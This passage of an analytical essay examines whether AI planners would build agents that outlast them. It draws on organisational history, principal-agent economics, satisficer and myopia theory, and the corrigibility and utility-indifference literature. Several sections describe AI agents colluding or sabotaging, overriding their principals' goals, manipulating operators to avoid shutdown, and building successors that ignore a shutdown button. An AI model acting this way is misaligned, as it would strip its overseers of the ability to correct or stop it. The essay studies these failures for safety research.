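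An agent that delegates work can also leave out the instructions for when to stop. Developers today worry mostly about agents that stop too soon. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes ends a long job by announcing what it would do next, so Anthropic suggests telling it to continue until the task is complete or only the user can unblock it. In the run with 1,000 agents, the harness sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. These remedies are sensible for an agent that gives up early, and that run had a time limit. If an agent copied the encouragement into a nightly script without the limit, the script would include instructions to keep going but none for when to stop. That omission is an easier problem than whether an agent that accepts being shut down will build others that accept it too.

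Delegation can leave nobody clearly responsible for the result. In the companies that Cornelißen describes, separate teams built overlapping subagents without common standards or clear ownership. Each team tested its own part, and nobody measured how well the whole system served the customer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating work also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and that it requires clear roles, clear boundaries and grounds for trust. Today's harnesses can transfer authority instantly, for example by giving a subagent a password, but accountability is harder to transfer because a subagent that has returned its summary and ended can't answer for the result.

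Anthropic warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad results overall, and its experiments on groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. If the charity's plan uses many agents, testing each one separately would therefore not be enough.

### Who decided to delegate

In nearly all of these cases, people had decided to use several agents before the lead model did anything. Anthropic's staff chose to use 1,000 agents for the second Fermat proof and made one of them the lead, which divided up the work. At Axiom, the staff wrote the blueprint and directed the agents. A Claude Code session is closer to the charity's planner because the model itself decides when to start a subagent, though it has a tool for doing so and often has advice on when to use it.

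Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models did, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the company's claim that it is also better at delegating without being told to. But it sometimes delegates too much. Anthropic warns that delegating small tasks multiplies their cost and the time they take, and recommends either clear guidance on when to delegate or a fixed cap on the number of agents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a later model, still lists starting more subagents than a task needs as a behaviour that developers may have to correct.

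A planner that scored plans accurately and counted the resources they use would not do this. The excess suggests that these models delegate partly out of habits from training, much as Veedrac's model returned a script because training had made it good at writing scripts. That weakens the inference that a model starts subagents because it has worked out that they are the best way to reach its goal. But this is not reassuring, because a system with such a habit might propose an agent even for an errand that a shop could handle.

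Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trained Opus 5, so it is unclear why the model delegates readily. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has disclosed more. When it trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, it gave the lead model an extra reward for starting subagents in parallel, because the model otherwise tended to work alone. Moonshot reduced this reward as training went on, so that success at the task counted for more. It reported that the resulting teams, with up to 100 subagents, finished some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

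Moonshot needed the extra reward because delegation was not the obvious choice. But a model that rarely tries subagents will rarely learn how useful they are, and the reward may simply have made it try them often enough to learn this. The speed of the finished system supports this explanation. A plan that uses agents can be the better plan even when a model does not come up with it unaided.

The evidence from current products is therefore stronger for the third premise than for the fourth. Teams of agents outperform single agents on large jobs that divide into parts, especially where a computer can check the parts. But these results compare one agent with several, while the fourth premise is about whether plans that build an agent are better than plans that build none. They also provide little evidence about whether a planner would think of building an agent if it had no delegation tool and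 no training in using one. A closer test would be to ask a model for written plans to reach various goals, without mentioning agents, and count how many of the plans it ranked highest included one.

### Models that help to build the next model

Developers also use AI agents to build the agents' successors. In October 2025 OpenAI publicly set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still decide to build each new model and choose which tasks to hand over, so the delegation is part of the researchers' plan, not an AI's. This practice does support the earlier reply to Salib that developers would have AIs improve AI whether or not the AIs were reluctant.

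## Organisations founded to carry out a plan

People delegated open-ended work long before they had AI agents, usually by founding an organisation. Founding the research organisation in the cure example is the human version of building an agent. The founders need an executor that can adapt to results, hire people with skills that nobody expected to need, and carry on when members leave. An executor that can do all this may also carry on after it has reached its goal. Two campaigns against diseases, one American and one international, differed in this respect.

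### Polio and smallpox

In January 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. O'Connor built it up to 3,100 county chapters (Baghdady and Maddock 2008, *Marching to a Different Mission*). Small gifts from tens of millions of Americans paid for research, training and patient care. By 1954, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, the foundation received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although several other diseases were greater threats to public health.

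O'Connor saw early that success would be a problem for the foundation. When Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with its money in 1951, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete. He recruited Melvin Glasser to worry about the foundation's future. In 1954 the foundation had Gallup and Columbia University survey the public and its own volunteers. The results suggested that the foundation could probably take on other health problems if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class volunteers. O'Connor decided that closing the foundation would be a "criminal disservice" to the country.

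Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the charity relied on small gifts. Glasser considered old age a huge public health concern, but he and his colleagues rejected it, partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. They rejected mental illness partly because they could not think of enough useful work for volunteers. They chose arthritis and birth defects. By 1956 O'Connor was looking for a goal to suit the organisation, which Roosevelt had created in 1938 to reach a goal he already had.

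The public was slow to accept the new goals. Donations had begun to fall from a peak of more than $64 million soon after the vaccine succeeded in 1955. In 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would become a "flexible force" against disease in general. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. Many volunteers left. Donations kept falling until 1965, when they rose after the foundation had left arthritis to another charity and concentrated on birth defects. The foundation is now the March of Dimes, whose *Our mission* describes its work on the health of mothers and babies as an evolution of the fight against polio.

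The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox on 1 January 1967, aiming to eradicate the disease in ten years. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, explains why a detailed master plan would not have worked. WHO could not compel any country to take part, and wars, floods and changes of government kept disrupting the work. WHO deliberately called its handbook for staff a draft and encouraged them to adapt it. It never had more than 150 professional staff on the campaign at once, but at times they guided as many as 150,000 workers. The last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977.

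Most of the campaign then closed down. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a later chapter of the same history, reports that the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980 and that the commission which had certified this was dissolved at the same time. WHO's regional offices moved the remaining work into their general programmes for immunisation and disease control. A small unit in Geneva stayed open until the end of 1987 to investigate rumours of new cases, maintain a vaccine reserve and study monkeypox, a related disease. At the end of 1980, 52 countries were still routinely vaccinating the public, but all had stopped by the end of 1984. Some armies kept vaccinating recruits for political reasons, and a few of those recruits passed the vaccine virus to people close to them.

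### Why only one of them closed

The campaigns differed in how they defined success. WHO's handbook defined eradication as zero cases of smallpox originating in a country. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, describes how countries had to keep searching for at least two years before independent commissions would confirm the result. The polio foundation's mission was to "lead, direct, and unify the fight", which does not specify when the fight is over. Even after the vaccine succeeded, there were patients to care for and people to vaccinate, so its leaders could reasonably say they still had work to do.

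The smallpox campaign's funding and staffing also made it easier to close. It depended on about $2.4 million a year that the Assembly had set aside for smallpox in WHO's budget, and on donations that never met its needs. The polio foundation had its own fundraising network, which could raise money for any cause the public would support. In 1969 only 20% of WHO's professional staff in Geneva and the regional offices, and about 5% of those in the field, had career appointments, so few expected to stay for life. The polio foundation had more than 80,000 volunteers in 1958, many of them devoted to their local chapters.

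For anyone founding an organisation, the most important difference may be who chose the next goal. O'Connor and his colleagues could choose one for the polio foundation. The smallpox staff could not, because their programme belonged to WHO, and the Assembly of member states set WHO's policies. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the smallpox programme was only part of WHO. Like the polio foundation, WHO remained a capable organisation after its success, and many people who had worked on smallpox took their methods to campaigns against other diseases. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and people who had run the smallpox campaign wrote its official history.

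The sociologist David Sills studied the polio foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation announced its new goals. His later encyclopaedia article *Voluntary Associations* discusses two ways organisations change direction. In *goal displacement*, members come to treat procedures as ends in themselves, or leaders care most about keeping their positions. Sills's example is the union official who does not want to go back to the workbench. In *goal succession*, an organisation adopts a new goal when it has achieved the old one or the old one no longer matters. The armies that kept vaccinating look like a case of displacement, and the polio foundation is a clear case of succession.

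Sills counts the Red Cross and the YMCA as successful cases of succession because they took on new work and grew. His unsuccessful cases include the Townsend Organization, which campaigned for national pensions during the Depression and was later reduced to selling goods to keep itself going. He is judging how well an organisation adapts and survives. A founder who wanted only a cure might prefer the example of the Sons of Liberty, an American group that dissolved once the Revolution had achieved its anti-British aims.

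### Agency costs and founders' tools

Economists study delegation as a *principal–agent problem*. The principal wants something done, and the agent (called the executor above) does it on the principal's behalf. The executor usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting costs into three parts in 1976, as TheoryHub's *Agency costs* summarises. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to watch the executor. *Bonding costs* are what the executor spends to guarantee good behaviour. *Residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the two have different interests.

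Suppose the charity founds a research institute, and its director would waste 20 units of the budget if nobody checked. An auditor costs 4 units and reduces the waste to 8. A second auditor would cost another 4 but reduce the waste by only 2 more, so the charity hires just one. The director then spends 1 unit on a legal guarantee to stay within the charter, which reduces the waste from 8 to 6. The total agency cost is 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 units. The charity could reduce the waste further, but only by spending more than it would save. Accepting some residual loss is sensible when the loss is money, but if it included a small chance of disaster, the second auditor might well be worth hiring.

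Founders can also use a narrow charter to limit in advance what an organisation may do, but Sills warned that stating goals explicitly does not guarantee that an organisation will pursue them. The polio foundation's leaders replaced its mission with a much broader one, and donors who disliked the change could only stop giving.

A *sunset clause* closes an organisation on a set date unless somebody renews it. The smallpox campaign had a looser version. Its certifying commission recommended keeping a team in Geneva until at least the end of 1985, and the team stayed two years longer. A strict limit can come too soon. If WHO had treated its ten-year goal as a closing date, the campaign would have ended almost ten months before the last outbreak. Founders who need an adaptable executor because they cannot predict the work will also struggle to predict when it should end.

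A test of completion avoids this problem, but someone other than those carrying out the plan should apply it. Staff may never declare the work finished if they want to keep their jobs, or may declare it finished too early if they are under pressure to succeed. WHO's commissions guarded against false success, and the checks continued after the commissions had finished. Between 1980 and 1984, WHO's laboratories received 193 requests from 28 countries about suspected smallpox and never found the virus.

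Boards are a more general safeguard. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that many kinds of organisation, including nonprofits, control agency problems by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Karnofsky's proposal for AI divides the work similarly, with people approving what the planner suggests. Part of Fama and Jensen's evidence is that organisations built like this have survived, but they could have survived without keeping to their founders' goals.

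The two disease campaigns give mixed evidence about outside control. O'Connor and three colleagues settled the polio foundation's new direction at a meeting in the Bahamas, and the strongest check came afterwards from donors. A committee of experts reviewed the remaining smallpox work almost every year. In 1986 it advised WHO to stop maintaining the vaccine reserve and phase out its monkeypox work, though both were among the committee's own responsibilities.

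### Does the economics apply to AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks research on delegation should make people less worried about AI. His 2019 post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and gradually take control from people. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous *agency rents*, the extra gains an executor can make because the principal cannot see everything the executor knows and does. For example, a laboratory might charge the charity 35 units for work it would have done for 30.

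Hanson expected such losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so a more capable executor would leave the principal better off overall. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational executors and still tend to produce modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

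Armstrong answered with examples of real monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. Armstrong argued that economists study delegation where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and that such institutions may not be able to control powerful AI. One commenter objected that Armstrong's list of deposed child monarchs is a biased sample. If advisers depose adult rulers just as often, a large gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not make betrayal more likely.

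The most detailed reply came from Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano, who said he did not expect unusually high rents. He was concerned that AI systems might collect ordinary rents, grow rich and influential, and later come into conflict with people. Models of agency rents measure how much an executor can gain, but not what it does with those gains.

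Carlier and Davidson also considered an AI that causes a disaster while doing its assigned task. Most economic models rule out this kind of accident by assuming that the principal knows every action the executor could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a catastrophe, and that the literature should not be taken to show that this cannot happen. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the executor.

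Hanson replied in the comments that people can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so anyone who thinks this matters should build models of it. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted expected such models to reveal little, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the supply and demand model is also simple, but useful.

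Carlier and Davidson are right that existing models give the charity little reassurance. The charity worries about actions it has not thought of, and a model that assumes the charity has thought of every action cannot be used to estimate that danger. But this does not show that cleverer executors are more dangerous, and Hanson's request for evidence is still fair.

### How far the comparison goes

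*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to delegating AI systems if the executor has information that the principal lacks and their goals conflict. An AI running a laboratory would easily meet the first condition. Whether its goals would conflict with the charity's depends on how its makers build it. Some conflict is almost certain in organisations, because they consist of people who want salaries, status and interesting work, but an AI might have no career to protect. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post suggested that people would direct an AI by setting its motivation, so the terms would in effect be self-enforcing.

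In principle, then, the charity might give an AI a more exact goal than it could give an institute, but developers do not yet have such precise control. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task.

A precisely stated goal can also fail to capture what people want. If WHO had asked only for zero reported cases of smallpox, its staff could have succeeded by persuading clinics to stop reporting. People who had joined the campaign to end the disease would have understood that nobody meant this. An AI might understand it too, but still pursue the goal as written.

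The private interests that lead an organisation away from its goal can also restrain it. When O'Connor changed the polio foundation's mission, volunteers could leave and donors could stop giving. An arthritis charity's national officials favoured a merger with the foundation, but the local chapters refused to support it. By contrast, a thousand copies of one AI model might all accept a new goal for the same reason, leaving nobody in the group to object.

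People also had time to react. The foundation spent five years planning its new programme and announced it at a press conference. It had to obey the law, pay its staff and persuade the public to support it, so it could not have pursued a harmful new goal for long without help from many people. An AI agent could change its activities overnight. If it needs only a rented computer and a few online accounts, it might continue as long as somebody pays the bill, and the bill could be too small for anyone to notice.

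## Bounded and short-sighted planners that build unbounded agents

A cautious charity might try to avoid such an agent by making its planner less ambitious. It could have the planner accept any plan that is good enough, give it a goal that can be finished, or score it only on results within a day. Any of these limits would probably make the planner itself less worrying. But under the sixth premise of the argument, a planner's limits need not apply to what it builds, and these three are among the best-studied examples of such limits.

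### Which features a builder passes on

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls a design reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it would build only successors like itself in that respect. For example, a program that values only paperclips has stable values, because a successor with other values would probably make fewer paperclips. A design can therefore be stable without being good. *Reflective consistency* is weaker, because a consistent design would approve a successor like itself but might also approve a different kind.

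Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the general question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent would approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One concern was that risk builds up with each rewrite. If every rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore considered agents that rely on mathematical proof, since a valid proof adds no risk of its own if its axioms are true.

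Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits this approach. Suppose a builder will start a successor only after proving that all its actions will be safe, and the successor will act only after proving that an action is safe. The builder then needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem implies that the builder can establish this only for statements it can already prove itself. It would have to check every future action in advance, which defeats the purpose of a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around part of this obstacle, but finding a basic decision rule for agents that reason with probabilities remained an open problem.

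Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some first results for such agents. In one, an agent chooses its whole policy at the start to maximise *expected utility*, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks, this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without doing so. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, since the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. The result therefore does not cover the charity's case, where the reason to build an agent is that it will make decisions nobody could work out beforehand.

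In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubted that the problem was especially important for safety, because he expected a reasoner of human ability to handle it. He may be right about goals, since a builder has an obvious reason to pass on its own, even if Salib is right that it may not know how. But skill does not help preserve a feature that the builder's goal gives it no reason to keep.

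*Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it almost a theorem that an agent maximising expected utility will remain one when it modifies itself or creates subagents. The exceptions include cases where other agents care about its internal structure, or where it has trouble trusting itself. The post also argues that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into the equivalent of one that does, and considers this converse somewhat stronger. If that is right, a planner designed to do less than maximise might not stay that way.

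### Good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected result reaches a set threshold, while a *maximiser* takes the option with the best expected result. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer that aims for nine paperclips and stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected output meets a threshold of 10 units. A modest plan has an expected output of 12, and a plan to start a maximising agent has an expected output of a million. Both pass, and the rule does not favour either. Armstrong argued that plans of the second kind, which start a maximiser, may well be easier to find. A maximiser's decisions score at least as well as the satisficer's on the satisficer's own measure, so if some strategy would pass, handing the job to a maximiser would pass too. That strategy may be long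 and complicated, while starting the maximiser may take one step.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most cases. As several readers pointed out, a satisficer that already has a passing plan has no reason to become a maximiser. Its behaviour is undefined until someone adds a rule for choosing among the plans that pass, such as taking the first one or the one that uses the fewest resources. A quantilizer uses a more deliberate rule, picking at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of plans. In each case the safety comes from the rule, and the threshold contributes little.

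One reader found a case where a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected result of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected result before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turned herself into a maximiser first, she would hold out for ten, and her expected result would be nine, which meets it.

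This example explains an apparent disagreement about terms. Yudkowsky classes the satisficer as reflectively consistent because it would approve another satisficer. Armstrong's later post *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) denies that it is reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer would rather become a maximiser. Both writers agree that a satisficer is not reflectively stable.

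Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole policy before the toss, since the policy could include refusing the nine paperclips. The charity's planner does choose whole policies, so Sally's problem is not a strong reason to expect it to rewrite itself. Another reader described the more relevant danger. A satisficer can often meet its threshold effectively by building a maximising helper to gather resources, but the helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has what it needs. A third reader added that the helper need not be a maximiser, because a paperclip machine that copies itself would be dangerous enough.

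An obvious repair is to add an upper limit. In his 2017 post, Armstrong considers a satisficer that accepts only policies whose expected score lies between two bounds. In general it will not turn itself into a maximiser of the same score, since that might take the expected score above the upper bound. But in one of his examples it can do as well by choosing at random as by following a careful rule, and if it cannot modify itself, it might prefer not to receive information. Armstrong presents the design as a curiosity that is "not useful for anything directly".

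Even an upper limit on the expected score does little to limit the worst outcome. Suppose a plan's expected output must be between 10 and 15 units. A plan that has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of starting an agent that makes a million units, and otherwise makes nothing, has an expected output of 12. It meets the requirement, although it can only produce units by starting the agent that the upper limit was supposed to exclude.

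Some readers of the 2011 post thought that Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly and that its score should stop rising at the target. Under Armstrong's definition, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips passes a threshold of nine, because the expected number is ten. But if paperclips after the ninth count for nothing, the gamble is worth almost nothing, and a reliable plan to make nine is far better. Armstrong replied that this second design is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It avoids wild gambles and does not treat all plans that pass the threshold alike, but it has a different problem because it still maximises.

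### The cauldron

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this problem with *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the part of Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that searches for actions with a high expected score. An outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not.

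The goal is finite, and extra buckets earn no extra points. But the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broom can nearly always raise that a little. Even at 99.9%, it will use any spare resources to do so. It might fetch more water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Mickey wanted a broom that would "not try too hard", but the program contains no such instruction.

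A cure is a finite goal too. A successful trial still has a small chance of being a fluke, and an agent that repeated the trial forever would keep reducing that chance. If the charity's planner maximises the probability of a cure, it has a reason to prefer that agent to one that publishes the result and stops. The same reasoning favours extra agents. Suppose each additional broom set to watch the cauldron removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, and the second raises it to 0.99999. The gains keep shrinking by a factor of ten but never reach zero.

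Soares says the program also goes wrong because its score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. He warns that a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximise something different, such as memory efficiency. If the developers do not know whether any of them pursue their own objectives without limit, a safe overall goal may not protect anyone. The same warning would apply to subagents that the planner assigns to work on parts of a cure.

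### One day at a time

A *myopic* planner judges actions only by their results within a short horizon. This is appealing because such a planner should have no reason to mislead people today to gain an advantage later. However, it may still start something that outlasts its horizon.

Suppose the charity scores its planner each night on the day's laboratory results. Doing nothing scores 0, and starting an agent to run the laboratory robots and leaving it running scores 1. Stopping the agent before midnight earns no reward and uses some of the robots' time, which lowers the score to 0.9. The planner therefore recommends leaving the agent running.

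The planner's objective does not count what the agent does tomorrow, so the planner gains nothing by stopping it. The agent does not have to be myopic either. The instructions "test compounds until midnight" and "test compounds" produce the same results today, and the second is shorter. Today's score does not depend on how far ahead tomorrow's agents look, so myopia need not be reflectively stable.

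A one-day score is also a poor guide to a ten-year research programme. People could compensate by scoring each day's work on how promising it looks to them, as the training method MONA does, but the score would then depend on their foresight. The arithmetic of the example would change only if they also penalised the planner for leaving agents behind.

A myopic agent might also act as if it had a longer horizon without building anything. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from the agent in the next period. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose it believes that the agent in the previous period reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't press, its total is 0. By this reasoning it does better by not pressing, so it behaves as if it cared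 about the next period.

Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after period 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those agents expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains, so it has a reason not to press even though it cares only about its own period.

The post suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that ignores all such reasoning. One requirement is that an agent using it should never become or create a different kind of agent. *Causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of the other requirements but fails this one, because an agent using it can do badly when others predict its choices. For example, a negotiating program that always gives way at the last moment will get poor terms from anyone who knows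 this, and might do better by building a second program that never gives way. A commenter who compared the requirements with current training methods thought that those methods already encourage several of them, but that the ban on changing into something else would be hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to win out when a system reasons for long enough.

### Cutting the links to other agents

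*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a more direct remedy, aimed mainly at deception, which may become impossible to detect in very capable systems. Before comparing its actions, a system using LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, takes a diagram of what causes what and cuts every link through which an action would influence another agent's decision. It then calculates as though those agents will do whatever it already expected of them. The system therefore has no reason to tell a lie that works by changing somebody's mind, or to give orders to a subagent, because neither appears to have any effect.

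The method's effect is less clear when the agent does not yet exist. When the charity's planner compares plans, the research agent is only code that the planner might write. If the diagram marks the running program as an agent, the planner cuts the link between the code and the program's decisions, so writing the code adds nothing to the plan's score. If the diagram marks the program as a machine, like an automated factory, the link remains and the plan keeps its full score. The method therefore needs a definition of an agent that covers designs nobody has built.

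One defender regarded this as progress because it reduces the problem of specifying myopia to that of specifying agency. That is fair, but agency comes in degrees. Wherever the charity draws the line, a strong search would tend to find the most capable program that doesn't quite count as an agent.

Critics also worried about LCDT treating the planner's later self as another agent in the diagram. Cutting the links to that later self removes the planner's incentive to modify itself, but one reader objected that it also removes planning over several steps, and with it most of the system's usefulness. Planning does fail this way if the planner expects its later self to do nothing, because the first step of a long plan then looks pointless. But if it expects to go on reasoning as it does now, it can take the first step believing that the second will follow.

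LCDT raises a further difficulty for a planner that only gives advice, because the people who read the advice are agents too. If the planner applied LCDT literally, it would assume that no printout can influence the charity's staff, and so it would rate every plan as equally useless. The charity could avoid this by having the planner assume that people will carry out each plan exactly as written. The planner would then assume that staff start the program when the plan tells them to, but whether the program's results counted in the plan's favour would again depend on how "agent" is defined.

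### Limits that do carry over

A threshold and a one-day horizon limit how the planner chooses. A limit is more likely to affect what the planner builds if the goal includes it as a condition on what happens in the world. Suppose the charity asks for a cure with total spending of no more than 45 units, including spending by any programs the plan creates, and with none of those programs still running a year after the cure. An agent that overspends or doesn't stop in time then makes the plan fail, so the planner has the same reason to avoid that agent as to avoid a drug that doesn't work.

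*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) similarly concludes that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could give itself one that rates every outcome as perfect. The charity's planner likewise has to predict what the research agent will do after the cure, and score it by the charity's request instead of the agent's own objective.

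Penalizing resource use in the goal also helps with the cauldron. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1,000 units and the penalty for each additional broom is 0.5. The first extra broom raises the chance of success by 0.0009, which is worth 0.9 units, so the program adds it. The second raises it by only 0.00009, which is worth 0.09 units, so the program doesn't add it. The calculation works only if the penalty covers everything the broom will use. If the penalty is 0.01 for the enchantment alone and leaves out the water and wood the broom then takes, the program will add the second broom too.

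The penalty must also fall within the planner's horizon. In the one-day example, a penalty of 0.2 for any program still running at midnight would reduce the score for leaving the agent on from 1 to 0.8, so the plan that stops the agent, at 0.9, would be better. A much larger penalty applied next week would change nothing, because the planner looks only one day ahead.

These limits are only as reliable as the planner's predictions, and a planner that maximises the chance of meeting all the conditions will still accept some risk of breaking them. Suppose the research team has a 0.90 chance of producing a cure within the limits. An agent would raise the chance of a cure to 0.93, but might break a limit even if it succeeds. The planner will use the agent if that risk is below about 3%, however much damage the breach would do. The conditions can also lead the planner to build more agents, since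 a second program that checks whether the first has stopped would make it slightly more certain that the plan had met its conditions. The charity would need to penalise the plan for the checking program too, and require that program to stop by the same date.

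## Whether acceptance of shutdown passes to built agents

A stopping date helps only if the charity knows in advance when the agent should stop. If the staff discovered in the programme's third year that the agent was ordering dangerous samples, they would want to stop it immediately, along with every program it had started. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The charity's planner hardly needs this property, because it stops by itself once it has printed the plan. The agent in the plan may run for ten years and build other agents, so both it and the agents it builds would have to accept shutdown.

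The planner may have a reason to leave acceptance of shutdown out of the agent it designs. Suppose an agent that nobody can stop has a 93% chance of finding the cure, and nervous staff have a 2% chance of stopping a stoppable version too early. The stoppable version then has about a 91% chance of finding the cure, so the planner recommends the unstoppable one. If the staff were more likely to save the research by stopping a faulty agent than to ruin it by stopping too early, the planner would prefer the stoppable version, but only because it made a cure more likely.

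### A button and two utility functions

The charity could instead ask for an agent that accepts shutdown and builds only agents that do the same. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to express this request mathematically in *Corrigibility* (2015). In their model, an agent takes a first action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees their choice and takes a second action. The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt to describe what they want. It may contain mistakes, which is why they need the button. The shutdown one, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down safely. The problem is to combine the two into a single function U for the agent to maximise.

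Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit real agents with this button. They studied it because shutdown is the crudest kind of correction. Simple programs just stop, and the difficulty starts with an agent capable of disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it or building new agents that have no button. They proposed five desiderata for U:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
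2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 units, a safe shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent then expects 50 units. Suppose also that reassuring the programmers would lower the value of normal operation to 95 units but cut the chance of a press to 10%. The agent would then expect 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 units, so it will reassure them whether or not anything is wrong. If a shutdown were worth 200 units, the agent would try to bring one about, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting the value of a shutdown at exactly 100 works only until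 the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong devised, adjusts the balance for each first action. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f. For a first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where E means the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have gained if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. The total expected value is then E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not there is a press, so the agent will not pay anything to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down properly, because f does not depend on the second action and U_S alone decides what the agent does after a press.

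### Why the agent declines stoppable machines

Since both cases are worth E[U_N | no press; a], the agent ranks its first actions by that quantity alone, as Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4. So until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves as though nobody will. It follows directly, as their Theorem 6 states, that the agent prefers whichever action has the higher normal utility given no press, no matter how small its advantage or how large the loss under U_S.

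In their example, an agent on a construction project writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that stops the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or software that ignores the button. Suppose the software that responds to the button lowers normal utility by 0.001 units, and machines that keep running after a press lower shutdown utility by 1,000,000 units.

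| | Stoppable software | Unstoppable software |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if there is no press | 99.999 | 100 |
| U_S if there is a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99.999 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if there is a press | 99.999 | 100 |

The loss of a million units makes no difference, because the correction adds the same amount back. The unstoppable software is better by 0.001 whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent chooses it even when a press is almost certain. After a press, the agent shuts down as it should, but the machines keep running.

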